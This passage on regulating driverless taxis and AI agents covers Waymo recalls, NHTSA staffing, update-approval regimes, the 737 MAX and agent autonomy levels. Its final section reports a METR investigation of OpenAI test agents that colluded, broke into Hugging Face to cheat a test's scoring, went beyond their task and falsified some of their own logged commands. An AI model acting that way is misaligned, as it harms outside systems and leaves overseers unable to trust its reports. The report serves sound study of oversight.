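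The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the assistant may have had a poor view of the bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency is also investigating an incident two days later on a special-needs route and another on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, by which time Waymo will probably have changed its software many times.

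### What "a majority" means

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. According to NHTSA's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of "a large number of reported incidents" occurred after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the fix failed, but the query could lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

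The public version of the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, but the total is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large a majority of the incidents came after the fix. The taxis drove for about nine weeks on the faulty release and for almost a year after the fix, while the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled. If NHTSA's count runs up to November 2026, it covers about eight times as many miles after the fix as before it. In that case, the rate per mile fell by about 85 per cent if 55 per cent of the incidents came after the fix, but more than doubled if 95 per cent did. School holidays and the extra attention that followed the first reports would change these figures somewhat. Even in the better case, many taxis passed school buses after Waymo had declared the problem fixed.

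Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. According to Education Week (2026), school districts in Austin and Atlanta reported violations to the police, who then issued citations, so the number of citations depends on somebody noticing violations and following up. Waymo's first known incident, on 22 September 2025, didn't lead to a citation. School was also out for part of the time since March. Still, the bus in the January incident carried cameras that film passing vehicles, and if other buses do too, several months of term time without a citation would be encouraging.

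St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that the company also said it supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software it can keep updating. The company has a point, because American recall law suits a faulty part that a garage replaces once. The software NHTSA is now asking about may no longer be running in any taxi.

In two later recalls, Waymo changed how it operated the taxis before it relied on new software. For a problem with flooded roads in April 2026, its interim remedy was to change operations. When its taxis had trouble around construction zones, Waymo took them off freeways, started updating the software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. An official can check a restriction like that by looking at where the taxis go, but checking that a new software version handles construction zones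 correctly is much harder.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for a software update that added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was an adequate remedy, after further crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests of them.

That remedy was harder to judge than Waymo's, because its success depended on how two million drivers responded to it. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems but were not part of the recall, so NHTSA couldn't simply compare cars before and after one change. Waymo owns all its taxis and knows which software each one runs, so NHTSA can at least be sure they received the fix.

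### Ways of governing change

NHTSA asked its questions about the school buses after the incidents. Other regulators try to learn about changes earlier.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a *software update management system*. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record its software versions and work out whether each update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before sending the update. This works well for headlamp software, where it is clear which approval an update affects. With an ADS, almost any retraining could affect how safely the car drives, and the manufacturer makes the first judgement on whether it does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts preparing the next phase of the UN rules on automated driving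 have listed "system updates and thresholds" as work to do, so it still seems undecided how large a change should trigger a new examination.

The UN approach assumes that cars do not learn while they drive. A fleet may send recordings back to the company, which uses them to train the next version, but each car's software stays fixed until the company sends an update. Without this assumption, an authority could hardly approve anything, because if every car in the fleet of 3,000 adjusted its own weights, there would soon be 3,000 different systems. Each would have driven 4,200 miles in four weeks.

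The Netherlands wants to rely on audits to govern AI models as well. It proposes an AI management system that would add to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and would also cover how a company monitors its models in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, authorities would then not need test procedures for each AI product or have to re-approve model updates.

The argument for approving a company's update process, instead of each update, is speed. If Waymo had needed a new approval for its November fix, and the authority had taken three months, its taxis would have kept passing school buses until February unless the company had taken them off the road. But Waymo's processes look good on paper. It has field monitoring, a safety committee and a safety board, and it found the cause of the fault within weeks. An auditor would probably have approved these processes,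 and the August release would still have gone out.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific method for medical devices. Since the law changed in December 2022, it has been able to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the expected risks and benefits. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might get permission to retrain it on images from more hospitals if each new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images.

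In a similar plan, a taxi company could promise to release a retrained pedestrian detector only if it misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in a test set that the authority keeps secret, and does no worse than the old version with prams, bicycles and wheelchairs. The authority would then know before the first sale how the company intended to decide about updates years later. But a plan covers only foreseen changes, and its tests will miss side effects that nobody thought to test for.

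*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, by London and Danks, makes the most far-reaching proposal. It compares driverless cars to new drugs, which also work in surroundings that nobody fully understands, and proposes approving the cars in stages. A company would first use simulation and controlled tests to find out where the car fails. It would then test the car on real roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and moving on to harder ones. In the last stage, it would measure the car's reliability in ordinary use, at first with trained engineers on board. The regulator could demand all the data, keep it confidential, limit sales to the conditions in which the car had done well, and order changes afterwards.

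London and Danks propose that the regulator approve an "ensemble" made up of the hardware, the software, and the models and constraints that describe where the car should work. They want a new evaluation whenever any part of it changes. A delivery truck that used to run between a freight terminal and a few depots would need a new evaluation if it started delivering to any address in the city, even if its software were unchanged. Remote assistants are not on their list, but adding them would fit the idea, and the case for doing so is strong after 12 January.

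They admit that such a regime would slow development and still involve testing on members of the public who never consented. They think the benefits justify the slower pace. That may be right for a first approval or a new city, but a full evaluation every four weeks would be impractical and would delay repairs as well as other changes.

| Approach | What the regulator learns | When | Would she have known about the August 2025 release in advance? |
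|---|---|---|---|
| US recalls and recall queries | What went wrong and what the company changed | After incidents | No |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | How the company manages updates, and what is in those that affect an approval | At audits, and before those updates | Only if the company decided that it affected an approval |
| Dutch AI management system | How the company develops, tests and monitors its models | At audits | Probably not |
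| FDA change plan | Which changes the company expects to make and which tests they must pass | Before the first sale | In outline, if the plan covered new predictions; otherwise from a new application |
| Staged approval, as London and Danks propose | How the whole ensemble performs in each set of conditions | At every stage and after every change | Yes |

Something like the FDA's plan seems the most workable for software that changes every month, with staged approval kept for new cities, new kinds of road and completely new models. Such a plan could have helped with the school buses if it had required Waymo to list and retest every feature that relied on the predictions. But a reviewer would have had to insist on that list before anything went wrong, which would require knowing how the parts of a driving system depend on one another.

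## The skills and staff that oversight needs

An official needs to know roughly how the parts of a driving system fit together, and to have time to study one company's software, before she will think to ask which features of a self-driving taxi rely on its predictions. Her agency can buy much of the other work that oversight requires.

In *The Road to Regulating Self-Driving Cars Is Long, Winding* (Communications of the ACM, 2016), Mary Cummings, an engineer who then ran an automation laboratory at Duke University, accepted that NHTSA would have to outsource some testing and didn't insist that it build its own facilities. But she worried that the agency lacked technical leadership and had nobody who could tell whether a carmaker or an outside tester was "doing it the right way". An authority that pays a laboratory for 3,000 simulated encounters can't interpret the result if nobody on its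 staff knows to ask how the laboratory chose them.

### Five jobs

| Job | What the person has to know | What the authority can buy or borrow | What it needs on its own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-case assessor | How engineers build driving systems, and how an argument can fail even though its evidence is true | Specialists in lidar or braking, track tests | Someone to choose which claims to challenge and decide when an answer is good enough |
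| Statistician | Rare events, mileage, biased samples | Large studies, simulation | Someone to set the question and the threshold before the results arrive |
| Crash investigator | Vehicle dynamics, sensor logs, software versions, how people behave around automated cars | Data extraction, replays, laboratory work | Someone who knows which records to demand before the company replaces them |
| Rule-writer | The technology, the legal need for objective tests, how companies will respond to a given wording | Research, draft test procedures | Someone who can tell whether a proposed test measures safety or merely suits the company that suggested it |
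| Senior official | Enough about the other four jobs to notice a weak answer | Advice | The person who makes the decision and answers for it |

UN Regulation No. 157, on Level 3 systems, is unusually specific about what assessors must know. They must be competent in two standards, one on faults in electronic systems and the other on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges the situation. They must also be able to connect both to cybersecurity. An assessor can meet these sensible requirements without having trained a neural network.

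Investigators can miss a defect when they don't understand the system, as happened with General Motors' faulty ignition switches. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund eventually linked it to 124 deaths. NHTSA already had a Wisconsin state trooper's report from 2007 that suggested the connection between the switch and the airbag failures, so more access to data wouldn't have helped. Its staff did not follow up the report, partly because they misunderstood how the airbags depended on the switch. An Inspector General's audit ordered after the recalls found long-standing weaknesses in data analysis, staff size and training at NHTSA's defects office, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

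NHTSA now has a division for advanced technologies in its enforcement office. One of the division's job notices is for a human factors expert, who studies how people use and misuse machines. NHTSA wants this person to know driving automation, use statistics on large volumes of data, and search crash records with both free text and coded fields. The job is close to the crash investigator's in the table, with part of the statistician's added. But only people who already have a suitable status in the federal service can apply, so the hire would move expertise within the government rather than bring it in from a driverless car company.

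The Office of Automation Safety, which writes rules and reviews exemptions, recruits from outside. Its engineering applicants need knowledge of only one of the fields NHTSA lists, which include robotics, software, hazard analysis and safety validation, so the office needs several people to cover them all. Applicants must also meet the government's general education requirements for engineers, which emphasise subjects such as statics, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. A computer science graduate who has spent five years training driving models may need more than her degree to qualify, such as a pass in a general engineering exam or a year's work under professional engineering supervision.

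### Staffing at NHTSA

In February 2025 NHTSA laid off 4 per cent of its staff as part of the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. News reports said that the Office of Automation Safety lost three of its seven people. *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) pointed out that Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting, also runs Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating. The agency called the cuts modest and said that it had kept the positions critical to its mission and was still considerably larger than four years earlier. *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff* (Laing, 2025) reported that the agency had grown from 675 employees in 2023 to 805 in fiscal 2024.

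Far more people left in the following months, when the government offered employees money to leave. Congressional data showed NHTSA shrinking from 772 people to 555, according to Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules*. Representative Frank Pallone cited reports that the agency had lost as much as 35 per cent of its expert staff. Carrier Management (2025) reported in June that NHTSA disputed that figure and said it was strengthening its automation office. By January 2026 the agency reportedly had 554 active employees, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

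NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists 782 full-time equivalents (each is one person's full-time work for a year) for fiscal 2025, 590 for 2026 and 544 for 2027. The drop in 2027 comes from moving 59 support positions, in areas such as information technology and procurement, to the Transportation Secretary's office. Without that transfer, the number would rise by 13. The 2025 figure is probably high because many people who had agreed to leave stayed on the payroll until the end of September.

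The number of people working on automation is harder to find, because NHTSA's budget tables count staff by fund and not by office. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, Senator Gary Peters cited reports that the automation office had lost as much as half of its staff or more, according to a transcript on Dailymotion. Jonathan Morrison, the nominee to run NHTSA, promised to look into hiring so that the agency could meet its goals. Senator Maria Cantwell later said that the office had at one point been down to four people, which fits the reported loss of three out of seven. The office now has three divisions and has been filling several positions under a procedure that skips the usual ranking of applicants, so it has probably grown.

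Even before the cuts, seven people were less than 1 per cent of NHTSA's staff. Others in research and enforcement also work on automated cars, but seven is very few people to write the rules and review the exemptions. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told senators he was astounded that the automated driving office of such a large country could fit in a McDonald's, according to Transportation Today's *Congress members warn 'gutting' NHTSA puts Americans at risk*. At the same hearing, Cantwell said that NHTSA had opened 41 per cent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, and blamed a lack of resources. That explanation is plausible, but new priorities could also have reduced the number.

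Some of NHTSA's problems are much older than the cuts. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules. By 2022 it had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service. NHTSA attributes some delays to the complex technical research a rule may need to meet the legal requirements. The carmakers' trade association complains that the agency is slow and says the industry needs an effective regulator.

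Nobody knows exactly which skills are missing. GAO's *Automated Technologies* (2020), an audit by Congress's investigative office, found that the Transportation Department had surveyed its staff about gaps in regulatory expertise and engineering but not in data analysis or cybersecurity. GAO made four recommendations, and all four remain open. In January 2026 the department said it still hadn't assessed the gaps in key jobs overseeing automation. It planned to do so after hiring a workforce planner but gave no date. FreightWaves' *DOT may not be ready to take on automation safety* reported that nearly a third of NHTSA's engineers would become eligible to retire within five years of the audit. Those five years have now passed, and experienced staff near retirement are often the first to take buyouts.

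The agency has also been thinly staffed at the top. Between January 2017 and September 2025 NHTSA had a Senate-confirmed head for only a few months. Morrison, who took over that September, had been its chief counsel and then led legal and regulatory affairs at a technology company, according to Foley & Lardner. He knows the agency's powers well, but he will depend on others for the engineering. An NHTSA organisation chart published after he arrived shows vacancies for deputy head, chief information officer and the lawyer in charge of vehicle safety standards.

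### How Germany divides the work

Germany's type-approval authority, the KBA, relies heavily on outside expertise. It decides whether to approve a vehicle type, but *technical services*, specialist organisations such as the TÜV companies, do much of the testing and document review. The KBA designates these organisations, and the manufacturer usually hires and pays them. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency issues approvals and can also act as a technical service.

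A technical service may assess driving systems from several makers, so its engineers gain experience that a small authority could not build alone. The KBA can also refuse an approval until someone explains the system to its satisfaction. In December 2021 it approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system to pass under UN Regulation No. 157.

But the KBA and its technical services also missed Volkswagen's diesel fraud. The laboratories could run the official emissions test, and the cars passed it, yet nobody in the European system pursued the question of why cars that passed polluted so much in traffic. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, and American regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation.

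The law the EU adopted in 2018 requires authorities to inspect technical services more strictly and to test cars already on sale, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered. The European Commission had also wanted to end the direct financial link between manufacturers and the technical services that test their cars, but governments did not accept a complete separation.

### What the FAA did not know about the Boeing 737 MAX

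The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design before anyone can fly passengers in it. It has far more engineers than NHTSA and much stronger powers over new designs. Yet it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 without properly understanding a piece of software that contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

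The FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so for decades it has authorised company employees to make some of the checks for it. It used to choose these employees itself, and they reported to FAA engineers. From 2009, Boeing selected those at its own company, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had a little over 40 people.

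The FAA divided the MAX's certification into plans and at first delegated 28 of 87 to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It also let Boeing approve the safety assessment that covered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the plane's flight-control software.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, made the nose rise too easily when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. When MCAS detected such an angle, it tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The first design worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when it received signals of both a steep angle and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

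In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the g-force would stay normal, so the software could no longer require a high g-force reading as a second signal. One faulty angle sensor could now activate it. The tail also has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on each movement to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot used the switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, MCAS could activate again five seconds later and move the tail by another 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected movements could move the tail as far as it would go, a little under 5 degrees.

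Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and counteract it within seconds. Its engineers had tried this in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed angle sensor sets off. In Indonesia, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the crew had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

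The FAA's test pilots knew about the low-speed version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training airline pilots needed told the Transportation Department's Inspector General that they did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing function, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2019 a review panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had been "fragmented" and reached "disconnected groups". The panel thought that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a closer examination, which might have revealed the danger.

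In a driverless taxi, a new prediction model could change the behaviour of a feature approved a year earlier. One official may know about the model and another about the feature, but the authority will notice the problem only if somebody's job covers both.

### What the reviews disagreed about

In January 2020, a committee of aviation experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation as a sound and well-established part of certification, and recommended improving it instead of replacing it. Boeing's employees knew far more about the aircraft than any official could, and the FAA could not have hired enough people to do all the work itself.

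The House transportation committee's final report that September was much harsher. It blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also reported that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

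The two conclusions are compatible. A regulator can reasonably let a manufacturer's engineers do most of the checks if its own staff know which assumptions everything else depends on and check those themselves. For MCAS, the most important assumption was that pilots would respond within a few seconds. One FAA human factors specialist with a complete description of the system and an afternoon in a simulator might have been more useful than another hundred people reading documents.

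A company can still deceive an authority that has expert staff. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for training requirements, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families.

Senior officials can also have the right information and still make a poor decision. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency had already told airlines how pilots should respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after that estimate.

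The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once for each steep-angle event, and never push harder than a pilot can pull. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also restored the FAA's authority over which company employees work on its behalf, and barred the agency from delegating approval of certain critical new features before reviewing the assumptions behind them.

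These reforms mostly concerned design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory hadn't put back four bolts. The NTSB found that the FAA's ineffective oversight of repeated manufacturing problems had contributed to the accident. The agency had learned to ask better questions about flight-control software but still hadn't dealt with known weaknesses in manufacturing.

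### Who pays the assessor

Authorities that lack expertise most often rely on technical services and independent auditors, but these may be too lenient with a manufacturer that pays them. The evidence on this is unusually good, although it comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution checked by outside auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment with 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old arrangement often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Those under the new arrangement were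 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

An authority could copy most of this for driverless cars by charging manufacturers a fee and choosing the assessor itself. Repeating the assessor's work is harder, because a safety case has no single correct reading. But the authority could give a few safety cases to a second assessor who hasn't seen the first one's conclusions, and compare the flaws they find. The experiment also depended on having plenty of qualified auditors. ITF notes that skills in AI for vehicles are concentrated in the private sector, which makes it hard for authorities to build their own. If only twenty people can properly assess an end-to-end driving model, most have probably worked for one of the companies.

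### Sharing and borrowing experts

Authorities can also pool what they know. The UN workshop on implementing Regulation No. 185, which first met on 15 October 2026, lets them exchange experience and interpretations and recommend changes to the rules. Canada, France and Japan chair it together. If a Japanese assessor finds a common flaw in how companies count pedestrians, a French one could be looking for it a month later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the TÜV Association, whose members carry out assessments for money, and OICA, the international association of carmakers, share the secretariat. The two associations have much of the relevant knowledge, but manufacturers may share less with a workshop that their competitors attend, and an authority may hesitate to describe a manufacturer's mistakes there.

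Congress tried to pool expertise within the United States government by ordering the Transportation Department to set up a centre of excellence for automated systems. The department's *HASS COE Staffing Plan* (2021) quotes the law's aim of giving it a workforce "capable of reviewing, assessing, and validating the safety of automated technologies". Pooling makes sense because an expert on neural networks could help with trains and lorries as well as taxis. But the department can't have made full use of such a centre if, five years later, it still hadn't assessed which skills its agencies lacked.

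Secondments bring in current knowledge more quickly. Cummings joined NHTSA as a safety adviser in 2021, five years after she criticised its lack of expertise. She had to stay out of matters concerning Tesla after complaints that her earlier criticism of the company and her seat on a supplier's board made her biased. An engineer on loan from Waymo would have a worse conflict of interest, and would return to the company with what she had learned about its competitors. University researchers are easier to borrow, but they have rarely worked on a commercial driving system. People from industry may be most useful if they teach the authority's staff how such systems work but don't see any company's confidential files.

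### Paying more

An NHTSA job notice that closed in April 2026, reposted by FreshGovJobs, offered an automated-vehicle engineer $102,415 to $187,093 a year. Leading engineers at driverless car companies can earn several times as much, largely in shares. NHTSA can't match that, but it only needs people who understand the companies' models well enough to challenge their designers, and some of those people may accept lower pay for interesting public work.

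The best evidence that higher pay attracts better applicants comes from a Mexican government programme. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, describes how the programme advertised the same jobs at 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month, depending on the recruitment site. The higher pay attracted applicants who scored better on an intelligence test and had earned more before, and they were no less motivated by public service. These were community development jobs, so the result may not apply to software engineers with offers from Alphabet. GAO recommended that the Transportation Department find out how well special payments and other recruiting methods work for jobs overseeing automation. The department agreed but has not yet given GAO the information.

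### AI tools for documents and logs

AI models can do some of the reading. The lawyers who investigated Cruise collected more than 205,000 documents, and an office of ten people couldn't read that many in a year. A model could sort them in hours, find every message that mentions the pedestrian, and flag something engineers discussed that morning that the crash report leaves out. It could also compare two versions of a safety case and list every claim whose evidence has changed.

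The official can check such a tool without reading everything. Suppose it marks 5,000 of the documents as relevant and discards 200,000. She has somebody read 300 of the discarded ones, chosen at random. If none of them is relevant, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the discarded documents are. The tool could still have missed almost 2,000 relevant documents, including the message about the car dragging a woman. For a question that serious, she would use a second tool or search directly for the few engineers who examined the video.

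The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Within weeks, some employees told CNN that it had cited nonexistent studies. Models have improved a great deal since then. An invented study is easy to catch by looking it up, but catching an incorrect explanation of why a driving model is safe requires someone who understands driving models.

A good AI tool with access to Waymo's design documents might well have generated the question about the company's predictions without prompting. NHTSA's few automation engineers could then spend their time assessing the company's answers instead of finding the questions. But companies will use the same kind of tool to write their safety cases, and they will soon be able to produce a persuasive 2,000-page document for almost nothing.

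## AI agents outside vehicles, for which no levels are agreed

The software that sorts an official's documents becomes an *AI agent* once it can also act on them, for instance by answering an email or changing a file. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. The environment might be a web browser, a company's accounts or a hospital's booking system. Many programmers already use *coding agents*, which read a program, then change and run it until it does what the programmer asked.

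An official who has learned to oversee driverless taxis can use some of the same methods on AI agents, such as asking the company for a safety case, auditing its processes and demanding its records. Testing and counting are harder to apply to agents.

A driverless taxi company has to decide which streets and weather its cars are for, but a general-purpose agent works wherever its user connects it. One customer might connect it to a practice copy of a shop's website and another to the program that pays 10,000 employees, and the maker may not know about either. Regulators can't draw test scenarios at random because nobody has set the range to draw them from.

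She also has no mileage from which to calculate a failure rate. She could apply the zero-event formula to tasks instead, but renaming a file and moving a bank's customer records would each count as one task. The formula also requires the tasks to be independent, and they are not, because agents that share a model, instructions and perhaps a way of communicating may well fail together. If 3,000 tasks without a failure come in groups of 100 that always succeed or fail together, they count as only 30 independent trials. They then rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent, whereas 3,000 independent tasks would rule out rates above about one in a thousand.

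There is also no equivalent of the competent and careful driver to compare an agent with. An official could compare a coding agent with a good programmer on a single repair. But the same agent may fill in a tax return an hour later, and it may run as a thousand copies at once, which no human professional does.

### Grading an agent by what its user does

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy for agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, some scales grade an agent by how well it performs tasks, some by its role towards the user, and some by the user's role towards it. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the user's role. They define autonomy as how far the developers designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguish it from *agency*, which depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do. For example, an agent that runs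 a calculator all day with nobody watching has high autonomy but very little agency.

If a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a fault in an online shop's checkout, the agent could work at any of five levels on one proposed scale of autonomy.

| Level | User's role | What the coding agent does | What the programmer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests lines of code on request | Makes the plan and all the important decisions |
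| 2 | Collaborator | Repairs some files while the programmer works on others | Edits the plan and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and makes the repair, and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Makes the repair alone and asks before consequential steps, such as changing the live shop | Approves or refuses, and supplies passwords |
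| 5 | Observer | Makes the repair and puts it into use | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels. It cites SAE's driving levels as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a rival scale for software work, AL0 to AL4. It considers separately who carries out a task, who divides it into parts, who starts it, and who may change the way the person and the AI work together. This scale would distinguish a coding agent that looks for faults unprompted from one that waits for a request. Feng's levels don't record that difference, because by definition a user always makes the first request.

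### The coding agent at Level 4

Levels for agents have most of the weaknesses of the driving levels. An official who knows that the checkout agent is at Level 4 knows that it will ask before it changes the live shop, but not how often its repairs introduce new faults, or whether a mistake would misprint a receipt or charge every customer twice. An agent that works on a practice copy and one that works on the payroll can both be at Level 4, much as the valet-parking car and the San Francisco taxi are both at driving Level 4.

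As a partial answer, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an *autonomy certificate*, which states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and, in an *autonomy case* modelled on the safety case, argue that it behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it, though renewal would be quicker for minor changes. This improves on J3016, in which a driving level survives any update that doesn't change the roles. Keeping certificates current would be a lot of work, however, because a customer can connect a coding agent to a new database in an afternoon.

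I think their proposed test for a level has a flaw. In an *assisted evaluation*, testers first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, they repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The level depends on how much help the agent needed to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent and the checkout agent scores 70 per cent alone, 80 with approvals and 92 with advice, which puts it at Level 3. The company then installs a better model that scores 91 per cent alone. The agent is now at Level 5, even if the company has changed nothing else and the agent still has to ask before every step. The test has measured the agent's capability, which Feng and colleagues rightly wanted to keep separate from its autonomy.

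The developer chooses an agent's level, as a carmaker does for a car. If a law applied only to Level 5 agents, a company could add an approval button and call its agent Level 4. A programmer who gets 200 approval requests in a day will soon click "yes" without reading them. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

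Driving levels refer to a human being, but in Feng's scale the "user" may be another AI agent. A Level 2 agent, whose user is a close collaborator, might therefore be working with no person involved. An official would need to ask who the user is before she could infer anything about human supervision from the level.

### What METR learned at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was approving their individual steps, so they were at or close to Level 5 on Feng's scale. Feng and colleagues thought such agents might be justified in a closed environment where they couldn't affect the outside world. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, even from one another.

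METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account by outsiders. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

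OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196, which covered agents that had used the main message board. METR then checked for missing agents by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing. An official could use the same check on any set of records that a company has selected.

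METR established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. Their written reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat it, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway to help the other agents. The test itself contributed. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be beaten in the intended way, which gave agents assigned to those targets a reason to look for another way.

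An NTSB investigator would recognise this as useful work. It identifies a sequence of events, something like a motive, and a contributing cause, and a company could act on all three.

### What METR could not settle

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, some of the recorded commands are not the ones the agent ran. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. Investigators of the Tempe crash had many other difficulties, but they didn't have to consider whether Uber's software had altered its own sensor log.

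Nobody could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers, to read them. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they couldn't have done the job in the time they had without AI.

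METR also couldn't experiment on HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either. Investigators can alter and replay a taxi's drive, but METR couldn't replace HPIM's impossible task with a possible one to see whether it still cheated. The explanation therefore rests largely on what the agents wrote. The blogger James Henry searched METR's report and OpenAI's own for any mention of examining the model's internal workings and found none. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody had examined those workings.

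Under the agreement between METR and OpenAI, OpenAI set the dates and the two sides settled on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or whether the planned fixes would help. So METR learned much about why the agents acted as they did in one week, but nothing that would let an official estimate how often such behaviour occurs or judge whether OpenAI's next agents are safe.

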